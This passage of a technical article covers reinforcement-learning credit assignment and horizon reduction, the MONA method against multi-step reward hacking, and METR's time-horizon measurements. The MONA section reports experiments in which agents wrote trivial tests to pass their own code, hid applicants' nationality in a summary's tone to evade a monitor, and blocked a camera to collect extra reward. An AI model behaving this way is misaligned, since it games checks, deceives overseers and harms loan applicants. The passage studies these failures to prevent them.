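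The runs in these tests were also shorter than many that developers care about. WebShop agents trained with GRPO took about eight steps, and those trained with HCAPO about six. ALFWorld stops an agent after 50 steps. The TRACE experiments allowed up to 60 tool calls in training and 80 in evaluation, though many runs will have ended sooner. Software agents can average more than 60 turns and sometimes need hundreds. None of the five 2026 methods was tested on software engineering, where the need for better credit assignment may be greatest.

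### Choosing a method

GRPO is a sensible starting point because it is simple and provides most of the improvement in the best-controlled comparison. A developer should tune it properly before comparing other methods with it, and then look at its failed rollouts. If most of them go wrong from the start, they contain little good work for step credit to reward, and easier tasks or more preparatory training will probably help more. Step credit is more useful when failed rollouts often contain long stretches of good work before a late mistake.

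The choice of method depends on the task. GiGPO or GraphHCA can be added with almost no extra computation when states recur exactly. TRACE gives a training signal even when every run in a group fails, but the developer must know a short correct answer. If the environment is easy to snapshot, extra rollouts from a few important points give estimates that don't rely on anyone's judgement. Coding tasks usually meet only this last condition, and each continuation may still take hours.

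If a task offers none of these, the developer must rely on a critic, a process reward model or the agent's own assessment. The final reward should then keep most of the weight, and the developer should watch for step scores that rise while the success rate does not, because this is the first visible sign of gaming or shared errors.

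## Shortening the training horizon

Better credit assignment helps a system learn more from each long run but doesn't shorten the run. A developer can also design training so that the learner never has to connect an action directly with a result hundreds of steps later. Ignoring rewards beyond a certain step changes the objective, so it is safer to replace them with an estimate of their value, as a planner can at the end of its planning window.

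### n-step returns

Learning values one step at a time carries a distant reward back slowly. If the only reward comes after 1,000 steps, the first round of updates corrects the value of the last state, the next round corrects the one before it, and the start has to wait for round 1,000. An n-step return adds up $n$ recorded rewards before it uses an estimate:

$$Y_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n}).$$

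With $n = 50$, the reward reaches the start of the episode in 20 rounds. If $n$ covers the whole episode, the learner uses no estimate, only the full return with all its noise.

The recorded rewards depend on what the recorded system did next. If the system blundered three steps after a good action, a 50-step return counts the blunder against that action. One-step learning avoids this because it can assume a better choice at the next state.

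### Subgoals

In a hierarchical system, a high-level policy picks a subgoal, such as a state to reach 50 steps from now, and a low-level policy picks the actions that lead there. The high-level policy then makes only 20 decisions in a 1,000-step task, and the low-level policy can learn from whether it reached each subgoal.

Subgoals help with a problem that n-step returns do not address. Even with perfect values, a policy has to learn which action suits each combination of state and distant goal. In a maze, the right next step towards a far exit depends on the whole layout, but only the immediate surroundings matter for reaching the nearest corner. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) compares this with how a language model does better when it breaks a problem into simpler steps.

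The subgoal has to describe everything that matters later. If a coding assistant's subgoal is only that no test fails, its low-level policy can reach it by deleting the tests.

### Potential-based reward shaping

A developer can also add rewards for progress, but careless ones invite exploitation. If an agent earns 0.1 whenever a failing test starts to pass, it can break and repair the same test forever. Potential-based shaping prevents this. The developer gives each state a potential $\Phi(s)$, a rough score of how promising it is, and adds the following reward to each step from $s$ to $s'$:

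$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

With $\gamma = 1$ and a potential of 0.1 per passing test, breaking a test costs exactly what repairing it earns. Over a whole episode of $T$ steps, the added rewards cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the developer sets the potential of every final state to zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. No action can change that amount, so the returns of all policies from a given starting state shift equally and the optimal policy stays optimal. If final states keep their potential, an agent that gives up with nine of ten tests passing keeps a bonus of 0.9, which changes the objective.

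Shaping helps because the agent gets feedback on progress early. In the ideal case, the potential of each state equals the best return still achievable from it. The best action then has an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so a training horizon of one step is enough.

With a rougher potential, the optimal policy is only guaranteed to stay the same if training counts rewards to the end of the episode. If the developer stops counting after $n$ steps, the leftover term $\gamma^n\Phi(s_{t+n})$ depends on the agent's actions. The agent then maximises an n-step return in which the developer's potential replaces the learned value, so errors in the potential carry over into the policy.

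### More data and larger models

Park and colleagues tested whether enough data makes these techniques unnecessary. They studied offline reinforcement learning, in which the system learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try actions itself. Their four simulated robot tasks were moving eight cubes into position with a robot arm, solving 20-button and 24-button versions of the puzzle Lights Out, and steering a humanoid robot through a giant maze.

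Scripted controllers produced up to one billion steps of data per task, about a thousand times the usual amount. Each recording lasted 1,000 steps, or 4,000 in the maze. To remove other sources of difficulty, the researchers supplied exact positions instead of camera images and left out goals that were too unlike the recordings.

None of four standard methods solved all the tasks, and none succeeded with the eight cubes. On the 20-button puzzle, the best scored 20% with ten million transitions and 19% with a billion. Park and colleagues then tried networks of up to 591 million parameters with SAC+BC, a method that combines learned values with imitation of the recordings. The larger networks improved results on some tasks without fully solving them, and the largest took eight days to train. Other architectures, larger batches and five times more training did not fix the problem either, although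 some of these changes helped in the maze.

The same methods generally improved with more data when the tasks had only two cubes or 16 buttons, so the code and the recordings were probably sound. But this comparison doesn't show that task length was the obstacle, because a task with fewer cubes also has fewer possible arrangements.

### How value errors accumulate

For a more controlled test, Park and colleagues built a combination-lock task with 256 to 4,096 states in a row and two actions in each. The correct action leads to the next state, and the wrong one leads back to the start. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, so a state's true value is minus the number of steps left. They compared 1-step with 64-step value learning and trained each on the kind of recorded data that suited it best.

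As the lock got longer, the success rate of 1-step learning fell faster. The two methods had similar training losses, but the 1-step values were much further from the true values, and their errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little.

Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, give an exact account of this for a fixed chain of states. Let $e_t$ be the gap between the estimate at step $t$ and the next reward plus the next estimate. If the value at the goal is known, the error at step $t$ is the sum of all the gaps from there to the goal:

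$$\varepsilon_t = e_t + e_{t+1} + \dots + e_{T-1}.$$

The training loss measures each gap separately, so it can be small even when the gaps add up to a large error. Suppose every gap in the 4,096-state lock is 0.1. If all the gaps have the same sign, the estimated value of the start is off by about 410. If their signs are random, they partly cancel, and the typical error is 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4. With 64-step returns, only 64 gaps separate the start from the goal, and these errors fall to 6.4 and 0.8. A discount factor below 1 limits the accumulation of error to roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps.

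This problem arises when a learner calculates values from other values. GRPO avoids it by using the final result directly.

### SHARSA

Park and colleagues' own method, SHARSA, combines n-step returns with subgoals. It learns three things from the recordings:

1. A high-level policy imitates where the recorded system went, by proposing states it might reach 25 or 50 steps later on the way to a goal.
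2. A low-level policy imitates the actions that led from one such state to the next.
3. A value function, trained with n-step returns, estimates how good each proposed subgoal is for reaching the final goal.

When it acts, SHARSA samples 32 proposed subgoals and picks the one with the highest value. The low-level policy then chooses an action towards that subgoal. A variant called double SHARSA also samples 32 candidate actions and ranks them with a second value function.

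The table gives success rates in per cent with 100 million transitions.

| Task | SAC+BC, 1-step | SAC+BC, n-step | Imitation only | Imitation with subgoals | SHARSA | Double SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 36 | 22 |
| 20-button puzzle | 19 | 71 | 0 | 6 | 96 | 94 |
| 24-button puzzle | 14 | 21 | 0 | 4 | 64 | 72 |
| Giant maze | 36 | 91 | 6 | 27 | 53 | 68 |

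The n-step returns made a large difference in the maze and on the 20-button puzzle but none with the cubes, where only methods with subgoals succeeded. Only SHARSA and its variant had non-trivial results on all four tasks. No method mastered all four, and in the maze SHARSA did much worse than SAC+BC with n-step returns.

The averages also combine very different success rates. When trained on a billion transitions, SHARSA reached one of the five cube goals 99% of the time and each of the others 6% of the time or less. Its average across the five goals was 21%, down from 36% when trained on a tenth of the data.

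SHARSA also does not help when data are scarce. With one million transitions, it scored 0% on both puzzles, while 1-step SAC+BC scored 17% and 9%. With ten million, SHARSA was far ahead. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) likewise reports that SHARSA and two other horizon-reducing methods underperform on standard-sized datasets. Park and colleagues tuned each method on the largest datasets, which may explain some of the weakness on small ones.

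SHARSA divides the length of the value chain by a fixed number. With 50-step subgoals, a 1,000-step task needs 20 high-level decisions, but a 100,000-step task still needs 2,000. Park and colleagues therefore say that two-level hierarchies mitigate the accumulation of errors but do not solve it. SHARSA also assumes that the recorded behaviour is close to optimal within each short segment.

### When the recordings contain mistakes

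Xu and colleagues tested that last assumption on the combination lock by replacing some recorded actions with wrong ones. The 64-step method failed as soon as there were any wrong actions, even when 88% of the 64-step segments had none. They estimate the squared error at the start as

$$\frac{T}{n}L + \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)^2 T^2 \bar{A}^2,$$

where $L$ is the average squared gap and $\bar{A}$ is the average amount that a recorded action loses compared with the policy being learned. The first term shrinks as $n$ grows, and the second term grows.

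For the 4,096-state lock with gaps of 0.1, 1-step learning has a typical error of 6.4, regardless of the quality of the recordings. The error of 64-step learning is 0.8 with perfect recordings, 4.1 if each action loses 0.001 on average, and about 40 if each loses 0.01. A longer return can therefore have a much smaller or much larger error, depending on a loss per action that a developer might not notice.

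The proposed remedy, HQL, chooses the return's length separately at each point. It extends a return through a recorded action only if the value function rates that action at least as highly as the best of several alternatives sampled from a model of the recorded behaviour. On the lock, HQL had smaller errors than both fixed methods at every length. Across six groups of simulated robot tasks, it averaged 74%, against 49% for a fixed 8-step return. These scores came after a period of practice in the simulator. After learning from recordings alone, HQL averaged only 40%.

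HQL rarely used long returns. About 77% of its returns covered one step, 17% covered two, and none covered more than six of the 16 steps available. When Xu and colleagues removed the check and always used the whole window, the method performed worst on average in that comparison. The benefit apparently came from choosing which returns to extend.

They also used OCBench to test a version that treats 25 actions as one decision. Park and Levine (2026) built this robot benchmark in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, using scripted controllers that resemble human demonstrators. The 25-action version averaged 82% on eight tasks, against 53% with 100-step returns and 46% with 200-step returns, although each figure comes from a single training run per task. One weakness of HQL is that it relies on the value function's rankings, so a mistake that the value function overrates passes the check.

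### When shortening removes the answer

Nidadala and Guthi argue in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that shortening the horizon makes some tasks impossible to learn, even with unlimited data and perfect networks. They construct three small tasks in which a learner fails when it sees only segments of $H$ steps cropped from longer episodes.

In one example, the system chooses left or right at the start, then passes through a series of states that look the same either way. At the end, it receives a reward of 1 if it chose left and 0 if it chose right. The training segments begin after the choice and stop before the reward, so they are identical for both choices.

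**A delayed penalty.** At each step the system can be greedy and earn 1, or be patient and earn nothing. A single greedy choice sets a flag that triggers a penalty after the segment ends. Take $H = 10$, which gives 11 choices in this construction, and a penalty of 20:

| Behaviour | Reward before the cut-off | Penalty after it | Full return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always greedy | 11 | −20 | −9 |
| Greedy once | 1 | −20 | −19 |
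| Always patient | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A learner that maximises reward before the cut-off always acts greedily and gets a return of −9 instead of 0. A penalty of 1,000 would not change its training, but it would lower its return to −989.

Left and right lead through different states, but the system's internal representation merges them by giving both paths the same features. The states that would reveal the difference lie outside every segment, so the learner again has no basis for choosing between left and right.

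Nidadala and Guthi call a task and its dataset H-sufficient if the segments contain enough information to identify the optimal policy $\pi^*$. Formally, any policy $\pi$ that produces the same distribution of observable segments as $\pi^*$ must also have the same full return $J$:

$$P(\text{segments} \mid \pi) = P(\text{segments} \mid \pi^*) \;\Rightarrow\; J(\pi) = J(\pi^*).$$

The hidden commitment and the merged states clearly violate this condition. The delayed penalty fits the formula less well, because greedy and patient segments look different. Nidadala and Guthi still count it as a violation because the shortened objective ranks the policies wrongly. A developer therefore has to check both that the segments contain the necessary information and that the objective uses it to rank the policies correctly.

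### Does a value estimate solve the problem?

These results apply directly to learners that discard everything outside the segment. They apply less directly to n-step returns with a value estimate, although Nidadala and Guthi count these as horizon reduction too. Ordinary 1-step value learning uses the shortest possible segments, yet it can find the optimal policy in a small task if the system sees the full state and the recordings cover every transition, including the last.

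If the learner in the delayed-penalty task sees the flag and some recordings include the ending, it can learn that a flagged state after the last choice is worth −20 and an unflagged one is worth 0. Adding these values to the rewards before the cut-off gives −9 for constant greed and 0 for patience, so the learner picks patience.

The choice of action also depends on whose behaviour the values describe. Suppose the recorded system chose at random at every step. After a patient first choice, it was greedy at least once in 1,023 of 1,024 cases. The average return was therefore about −15 after a patient first choice and −14 after a greedy one. A method that compares single actions by their average return under the recorded behaviour would choose the greedy action. A method that assumes the best later choices would value the patient action at 0 and the greedy one at −9, so it would choose the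 patient action.

SHARSA also estimates the value of the recorded behaviour, but it compares subgoals instead of single actions. With 11-step subgoals, it could find the patient route only by proposing an unflagged state at the end. Just one in 2,048 recordings contains such a segment, so SHARSA's 32 proposals would rarely include one.

The other two counterexamples depend on what the system can observe. If the state records the initial commitment, the value of the final reward can pass back to the choice through overlapping segments, as long as the recordings cover both ends. If the state hides the commitment, or the representation merges the two paths, the value function must assign both paths the same value. A value estimate then cannot help, but the full return still can, because it links the first choice directly to the result. Giving the system a memory of the choice would also work.

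### Checks before shortening a horizon

The easiest way for a developer to check what cropping removes is to count how many training segments contain the first decisions of an episode and how many contain its final rewards. If either number is close to zero, cropping may have created one of the problems Nidadala and Guthi describe.

The developer can check whether the state leaves out important information by training two models to predict an episode's final result, one from a state in the middle of the episode and the other from that same state plus the earlier history. If the history clearly improves predictions on new episodes, the state lacks information that a value function would need. For a coding assistant, the missing information might be a requirement that the user mentioned at the start but a later summary left out.

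The developer can then run several existing policies to the end of the task, including one that does badly at first in return for later gains. If the shortened objective ranks them differently from the full return, the shortened objective rewards the wrong behaviour. This test can miss a problem if all the policies behave alike, so writing one by hand that accepts early losses can help.

For methods that learn values, as well as checking the training loss, the developer should compare the predicted values with the actual returns of the same policy and plot the error against the distance from the end of the episode. If the error grows steadily towards the start, a larger $n$ may help. Mistakes in the recordings can reverse that benefit, so the developer should try several values of $n$ and judge each by success on complete episodes.

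A system with subgoals needs a separate test of its low-level policy. If that policy often fails to reach subgoals taken from successful runs, better high-level choices won't help much. If it reaches them but the task still fails, the subgoals probably leave out something that matters later.

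## Training one step at a time with a judge who looks ahead

A developer can train a system one step at a time and leave all the looking ahead to whoever sets the reward, as in the investment example, where the system received credit for 20 days of gains on the day it paid. A judge, either a person or another model, predicts how useful each step will be later, and training reinforces the step according to that prediction. The main reason to train this way is safety, but it also avoids the credit assignment problem.

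### Multi-step reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the developer would not want. *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes single-step hacks from multi-step ones. A chatbot that flatters a user to get a good rating needs only one reply. A multi-step hack includes at least two steps that are each necessary for the high reward but not sufficient alone. For example, a coding assistant might weaken the tests early in a session and later submit code that passes only the weakened tests.

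Training on outcomes can teach an AI system to weaken tests so that it passes them later, because the reward for passing also reinforces the step that weakened the tests. Developers usually respond to a hack by changing the reward, which they can do only if they notice the hack. MONA is meant to prevent hacks that nobody would notice.

### The procedure

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training works as follows:

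1. The agent attempts the whole task, and the developer records every step.
2. The judge, whom the paper calls the overseer, estimates how much each action helps with the rest of the task, without seeing what it led to.
3. The developer adds this approval to the step's own immediate reward.
4. The training algorithm treats each step as a separate episode, so no later reward reaches an earlier action.

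Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximises the immediate reward plus everything that follows:

$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_a \Big( r(s_t,a) + \mathbb{E}\sum_{j=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-t}\, r(s_j,a_j) \Big).$$

MONA replaces the sum of later rewards with the judge's approval, $r^A$:

$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_a \big( r^I(s_t,a) + r^A(s_t,a) \big).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward. If the approval matches the value function of the best policy, MONA finds that policy. If the approval equals what a human expert would achieve from the next state, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it picks the best action at each step instead of copying the expert's.

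The paper also proves that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the current judgement, for example by making a bad action sound sensible. An agent may also take the first step of a hack because that step happens to score well, and then complete the hack. MONA therefore removes the reward for planning a multi-step hack, but such hacks may still occur.

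### The experiments

The paper compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the two that use language models, both methods use the same rewards and differ only in whether earlier steps get credit for later rewards.

In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Another copy of the model scores the tests for correctness but ignores whether they cover the problem. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and told the model to act as a bad programmer so it had room to improve.

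After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For one sorting problem, its test used a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. MONA's agent wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent received more training reward but did worse on thorough tests it had not seen. The paper shows the gap as training curves rather than as a percentage.

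A simplified calculation explains the difference. The test score has a tenth of the weight of the code score. Suppose honest and trivial tests both score 0.9, which counts as 0.09, and the agent's code passes 70% of honest tests but all trivial ones. In ordinary training, honest tests earn a total of 0.79 and trivial tests earn 1.09, so the agent is pushed towards trivial tests. Under MONA, both earn 0.09 at the first step, so the agent isn't pushed towards either. MONA doesn't give thorough tests a higher reward, so the greater variety in the MONA agent's tests probably came from habits the model already had.

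The second setting is a loan decision. The agent summarises an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it based on the summary alone. A monitoring model penalises summaries that refer to nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicts the rewarded decision every time, while cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that uses it can reach 1.

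The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4, and the monitor almost never objected. The agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. Given a Welsh and an English applicant with the same income and expenses, it described the Welsh applicant's finances favourably and warned about the English applicant's tiny surplus. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply. MONA's agent scored about 0.4 with or without the change. It gave up as much as 0.6 of reward, all of which depended on discriminating by nationality.

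The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid nationality in the tone. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a 4×4 grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The developer wants one box in the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both. Even if this takes all 50 allowed steps, the agent earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, while the intended behaviour earns less than 1.

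In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated exact rates from results that DeepMind had released. Ordinary training with PPO ended with 91.5% reward hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour. MONA ended with no hacking and 99.9% intended behaviour. The approval here was ideal because the researchers derived it from a policy that already did the task correctly.

MONA can remove the hack from an agent that has already learned it, as well as keep an agent from discovering it. In a further test, training started from an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA removed the habit in about as many steps as it needed to teach the intended behaviour from scratch.

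In a fourth setting, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of colluding but always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The experiment was inconclusive because ordinary training produced no lasting hack for MONA to prevent.

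These experiments provide little evidence about how much useful performance MONA might sacrifice. In all three successful settings, the extra reward from ordinary training came from a hack. A fair test would need a task where some good strategies look bad to the judge.

### Keeping outcomes out of the approval

Basing the judge's approval on what an action actually leads to can bring multi-step hacking back. The researchers tested this in the loan setting by giving each summary to a frozen model, letting that model make the decision, and using the resulting reward as the approval. Although the training horizon was still one step, the agent learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because the tone led the frozen model to make the decision that earned the reward.

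*MONA* therefore ranks ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest judge approves an action only if it would help the judge's own plan for finishing the task. A less restrictive judge, the kind used in the main experiments, predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues. This is easier than making a plan because people can often recognise a good plan they could not have made.

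The risk grows if the judge relies on a stronger predictor. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hint about nationality in a loan summary and correctly forecast a high reward, without mentioning that the developer would object. If the judge simulates the rest of the task, its approval follows the outcome even more closely. If it waits for the real result and assigns credit based on that, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

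This excludes several methods that help with credit assignment, such as Math-Shepherd, which labels each step by how sampled continuations turn out. These labels can be more accurate than a judge's prediction, but training on them also rewards steps that lead to success through a hack.

A developer can also train each action on the rewards from the next few steps and use approval for everything after that. In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons made the agent more likely to complete the task but also more likely to block the camera. With random errors added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, longer horizons were safe. A developer who doesn't know what the hack is would not know how many steps it takes, and would have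 to choose the horizon cautiously.

### A learned judge

Heath replaced the ideal approval in Camera Dropbox with approval learned from examples. Two simple classifiers estimated the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour and the probability that it was part of a hack. The reward was the difference between the two probabilities.

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
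|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row provides little evidence about safety. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and mostly ran each configuration once. An agent that rarely completes the task has few opportunities to hack it. Longer training might produce the intended behaviour or bring the hacking back.

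Heath recalculated the first two rows from DeepMind's results without retraining the agents, so those rows are not an independent replication either. DeepMind released the code for Camera Dropbox but kept some details of its language model training private, so outsiders cannot repeat the language model experiments exactly. The evidence that MONA works for language models still comes mainly from two tasks of two steps each.

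### Earlier versions of the idea

In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed approval-directed agents, which would choose the action their overseer would approve of most. His proposal describes how an agent decides, whereas MONA is a way of training one. An agent trained with MONA may still pursue a goal of its own and choose approved actions because they serve that goal.

Process-based supervision, which Jonathan Uesato and colleagues studied in 2022, rewards the steps of a solution as well as, or instead of, its final answer. Developers often add these rewards to ordinary training, so a later reward still reinforces earlier steps. This can fail, as it did in the loan experiment. The ordinary agent received feedback on its summary but was also rewarded for the later decision, so it learned to write summaries that satisfied the monitor and still revealed nationality. MONA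 also gives feedback on steps, but it prevents later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps.

Preference tuning already resembles MONA when people rate one chatbot reply at a time. MONA extends this to tasks with many steps and can combine the judge's approval with rewards from the environment.

### The dispute between Ngo and Shah

In 2020, AI researcher Richard Ngo argued against myopic training. He objected first that it makes the judge's work much harder. Training a Go program on outcomes requires only a rule for determining who won, but training it by approval requires a judge who knows the value of every move. Similarly, if training counts later rewards, someone who isn't sure whether an agent's email was a good idea can wait to see what happens, but a myopic judge has to decide immediately.

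He also argued that myopia itself adds no safety. Let $M(s,a)$ be the judge's approval of action $a$ in state $s$. A developer can convert it into a reward for ordinary training:

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a').$$

With $\gamma = 1$, and no approval left to earn after the final step, these rewards add up over an episode to

$$M(s_0,a_0) - \sum_{t\ge1}\Big[\max_a M(s_t,a) - M(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

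Each term in the sum is the difference in approval between the most approved action and the later action actually taken. The best policy therefore takes the most approved action in every state, as it would under myopic training. If that behaviour is dangerous, a short training horizon doesn't make it safe.

Ngo's third objection was that the agent could manipulate the judge. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda that would influence the judge. To decide whether the first paragraph is a good start, the judge has to imagine the rest of the novel, including the propaganda, and may be influenced by it. A judge who cannot predict later paragraphs in such detail might avoid this, but Ngo doubted that such a judge could train an agent for complicated work. Someone supervising the construction of a rocket, for instance, has to know months ahead which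 bolts the rocket will need.

Rohin Shah, later the senior author of *MONA*, agreed that approval is a handicap when the developer can specify the reward correctly. Both accepted that a myopically trained system might still plan far ahead internally. Shah's main reply was that small errors in a long-run reward can make catastrophic behaviour score well, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. His example was a boat-racing agent that went in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. Someone judging each action would not have approved of the circling. He added that the judge could be more capable than the agent, for instance by using other AI systems to help examine each step.

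### Testing the two arguments

Ngo's conversion is correct for an agent that can always find the most approved action, but real agents sometimes fail to. In the programming example, the agent's code passed all the trivial tests but only 70% of the honest ones, so it fell 0.3 short of perfect code after honest tests. Ordinary training on the converted reward subtracts this shortfall, giving 0.09 − 0.3 = −0.21 for honest tests and 0.09 for trivial ones, so it teaches the agent to make its later work easier. MONA doesn't teach this, because the second step cannot affect the reward for the first.

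Shah's claim also needs a qualification, because the size of the errors alone gives approval no advantage over rewards. Suppose a task has 100 steps and every reward is wrong by at most 0.01. The total for any policy is then wrong by at most 1, so the policy that looks best can be up to 2 worse than the true best. If approval is instead within 0.01 of the true value of each action, the agent can choose an action up to 0.02 worse than the best one at every step, which also adds up to 2.

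The advantage comes from how the method handles errors that are large but affect only a few states. In Camera Dropbox, the reward is wrong only when a second box goes into the hole, yet ordinary training taught the agent to prepare for that moment from the start. With one-step training, an isolated error in the judge's approval would change the agent's choice in the affected state without giving it a reason to seek out that state.

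However, a judge's errors may be linked. A judge who wrongly values a final result will probably approve every step that seems to lead to it. The loan experiment with the frozen model shows how this can happen when approval depends on outcomes. Random errors, like those in Camera Dropbox, are easier to deal with because they don't consistently favour one plan.

Shah also suggested reducing the handicap by letting the judge watch a whole run before rating its steps. Ngo replied that if a series of actions misleads the judge about the final state, the judge will approve of the whole series. The rule in *MONA* against using observed outcomes avoids this problem but leaves in place the handicap that Ngo described. No experiment in the paper tests Ngo's stronger claim that a judge able to train a highly capable agent would also be open to manipulation.

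### When a judge is enough

This method is enough when the judge can recognise a good step before seeing its result. For instance, an experienced programmer can tell that reproducing a bug is a good step without waiting to see whether the fix works.

The method fails when a judge can't recognise a good step until its results are known. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol (move 37 of the second game) that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A human judge would have discouraged it. Because the rules of Go define winning exactly, training on the result was more effective and also safe from this kind of hacking. Choosing between the methods is harder when good steps are difficult to recognise and the outcome reward is also unreliable, because either method may then reinforce the wrong behaviour.

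The size of a step also matters. If one step is writing an entire program, the judge may miss a hack inside it, and MONA offers no protection against that. Smaller steps are easier to check but require more judgements. If a person needs two minutes per step, judging a 50-step run takes 100 minutes, and judging 512 such runs takes about 850 hours. Most developers would therefore need a model as the judge, and that model's errors would become part of the reward.

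Before training, a developer can test a judge on runs whose quality experts have carefully checked. The judge rates individual steps without seeing what came next, and the developer compares those ratings with the experts' conclusions. The runs should include known hacks and successful strategies that looked poor at first. MONA will reinforce the early steps of a hack if the judge rates them highly. The agent is also unlikely to learn a good strategy if the judge gives its early steps low ratings, and a developer whose competitors train on outcomes may find that disadvantage hard to accept.

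## How far short-horizon training already carries

Before paying for training on distant outcomes, or for a judge to replace those outcomes, a developer should measure how well the existing model already performs. The most direct test is to run it many times on the complete task and on shorter and longer versions. If the model fails the long versions, the developer can investigate why by writing a correct plan, giving it to the model and running it again. If the model does much better with the plan, it had been unable to work out what to do. If it still fails about as often, it can't carry out a plan reliably for that long, and the developer needs to improve its reliability, which training on shorter tasks can also do.

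### How METR measures its time horizon

The best-known measurements of ability on long tasks come from METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR gives each agent more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each task six times. For most tasks it also pays skilled people to do the same work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time $t$:

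$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b}.$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when $t = h$, and $b$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

The human time measures how hard a task is. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

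| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The first five values come from METR's chart, as reported by Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last comes from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, for which METR added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays that value from the technology news site The Information, along with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long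 Software Tasks* put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months.

The longest measurements are the least certain. METR warned with its Mythos Preview result that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it was then using. METR needs both tasks that the agent completes and tasks that it fails to estimate a horizon, and it was running out of tasks that the agent fails. Even for Opus 4.6, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) also had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in version 1.1 of the suite, and relied on estimates for the rest.

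METR's time-horizon trend is more robust than the individual horizon values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning a 40-hour horizon into 17 or 92 hours.

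### From 50% to 80%

Developers usually need a deployed system to succeed more than half the time. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph of 50% success doesn't measure reliable performance. At 80% success, Mythos Preview's horizon was about four hours, a quarter of its horizon at 50% success.

If the figures of 16 hours and four hours are exact, $b$ in METR's curve is 1, so halving a task's length doubles the odds of success. The curve then predicts 94% success on one-hour tasks. It reaches 95% at about 50 minutes and 99% at about ten minutes. These last figures are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

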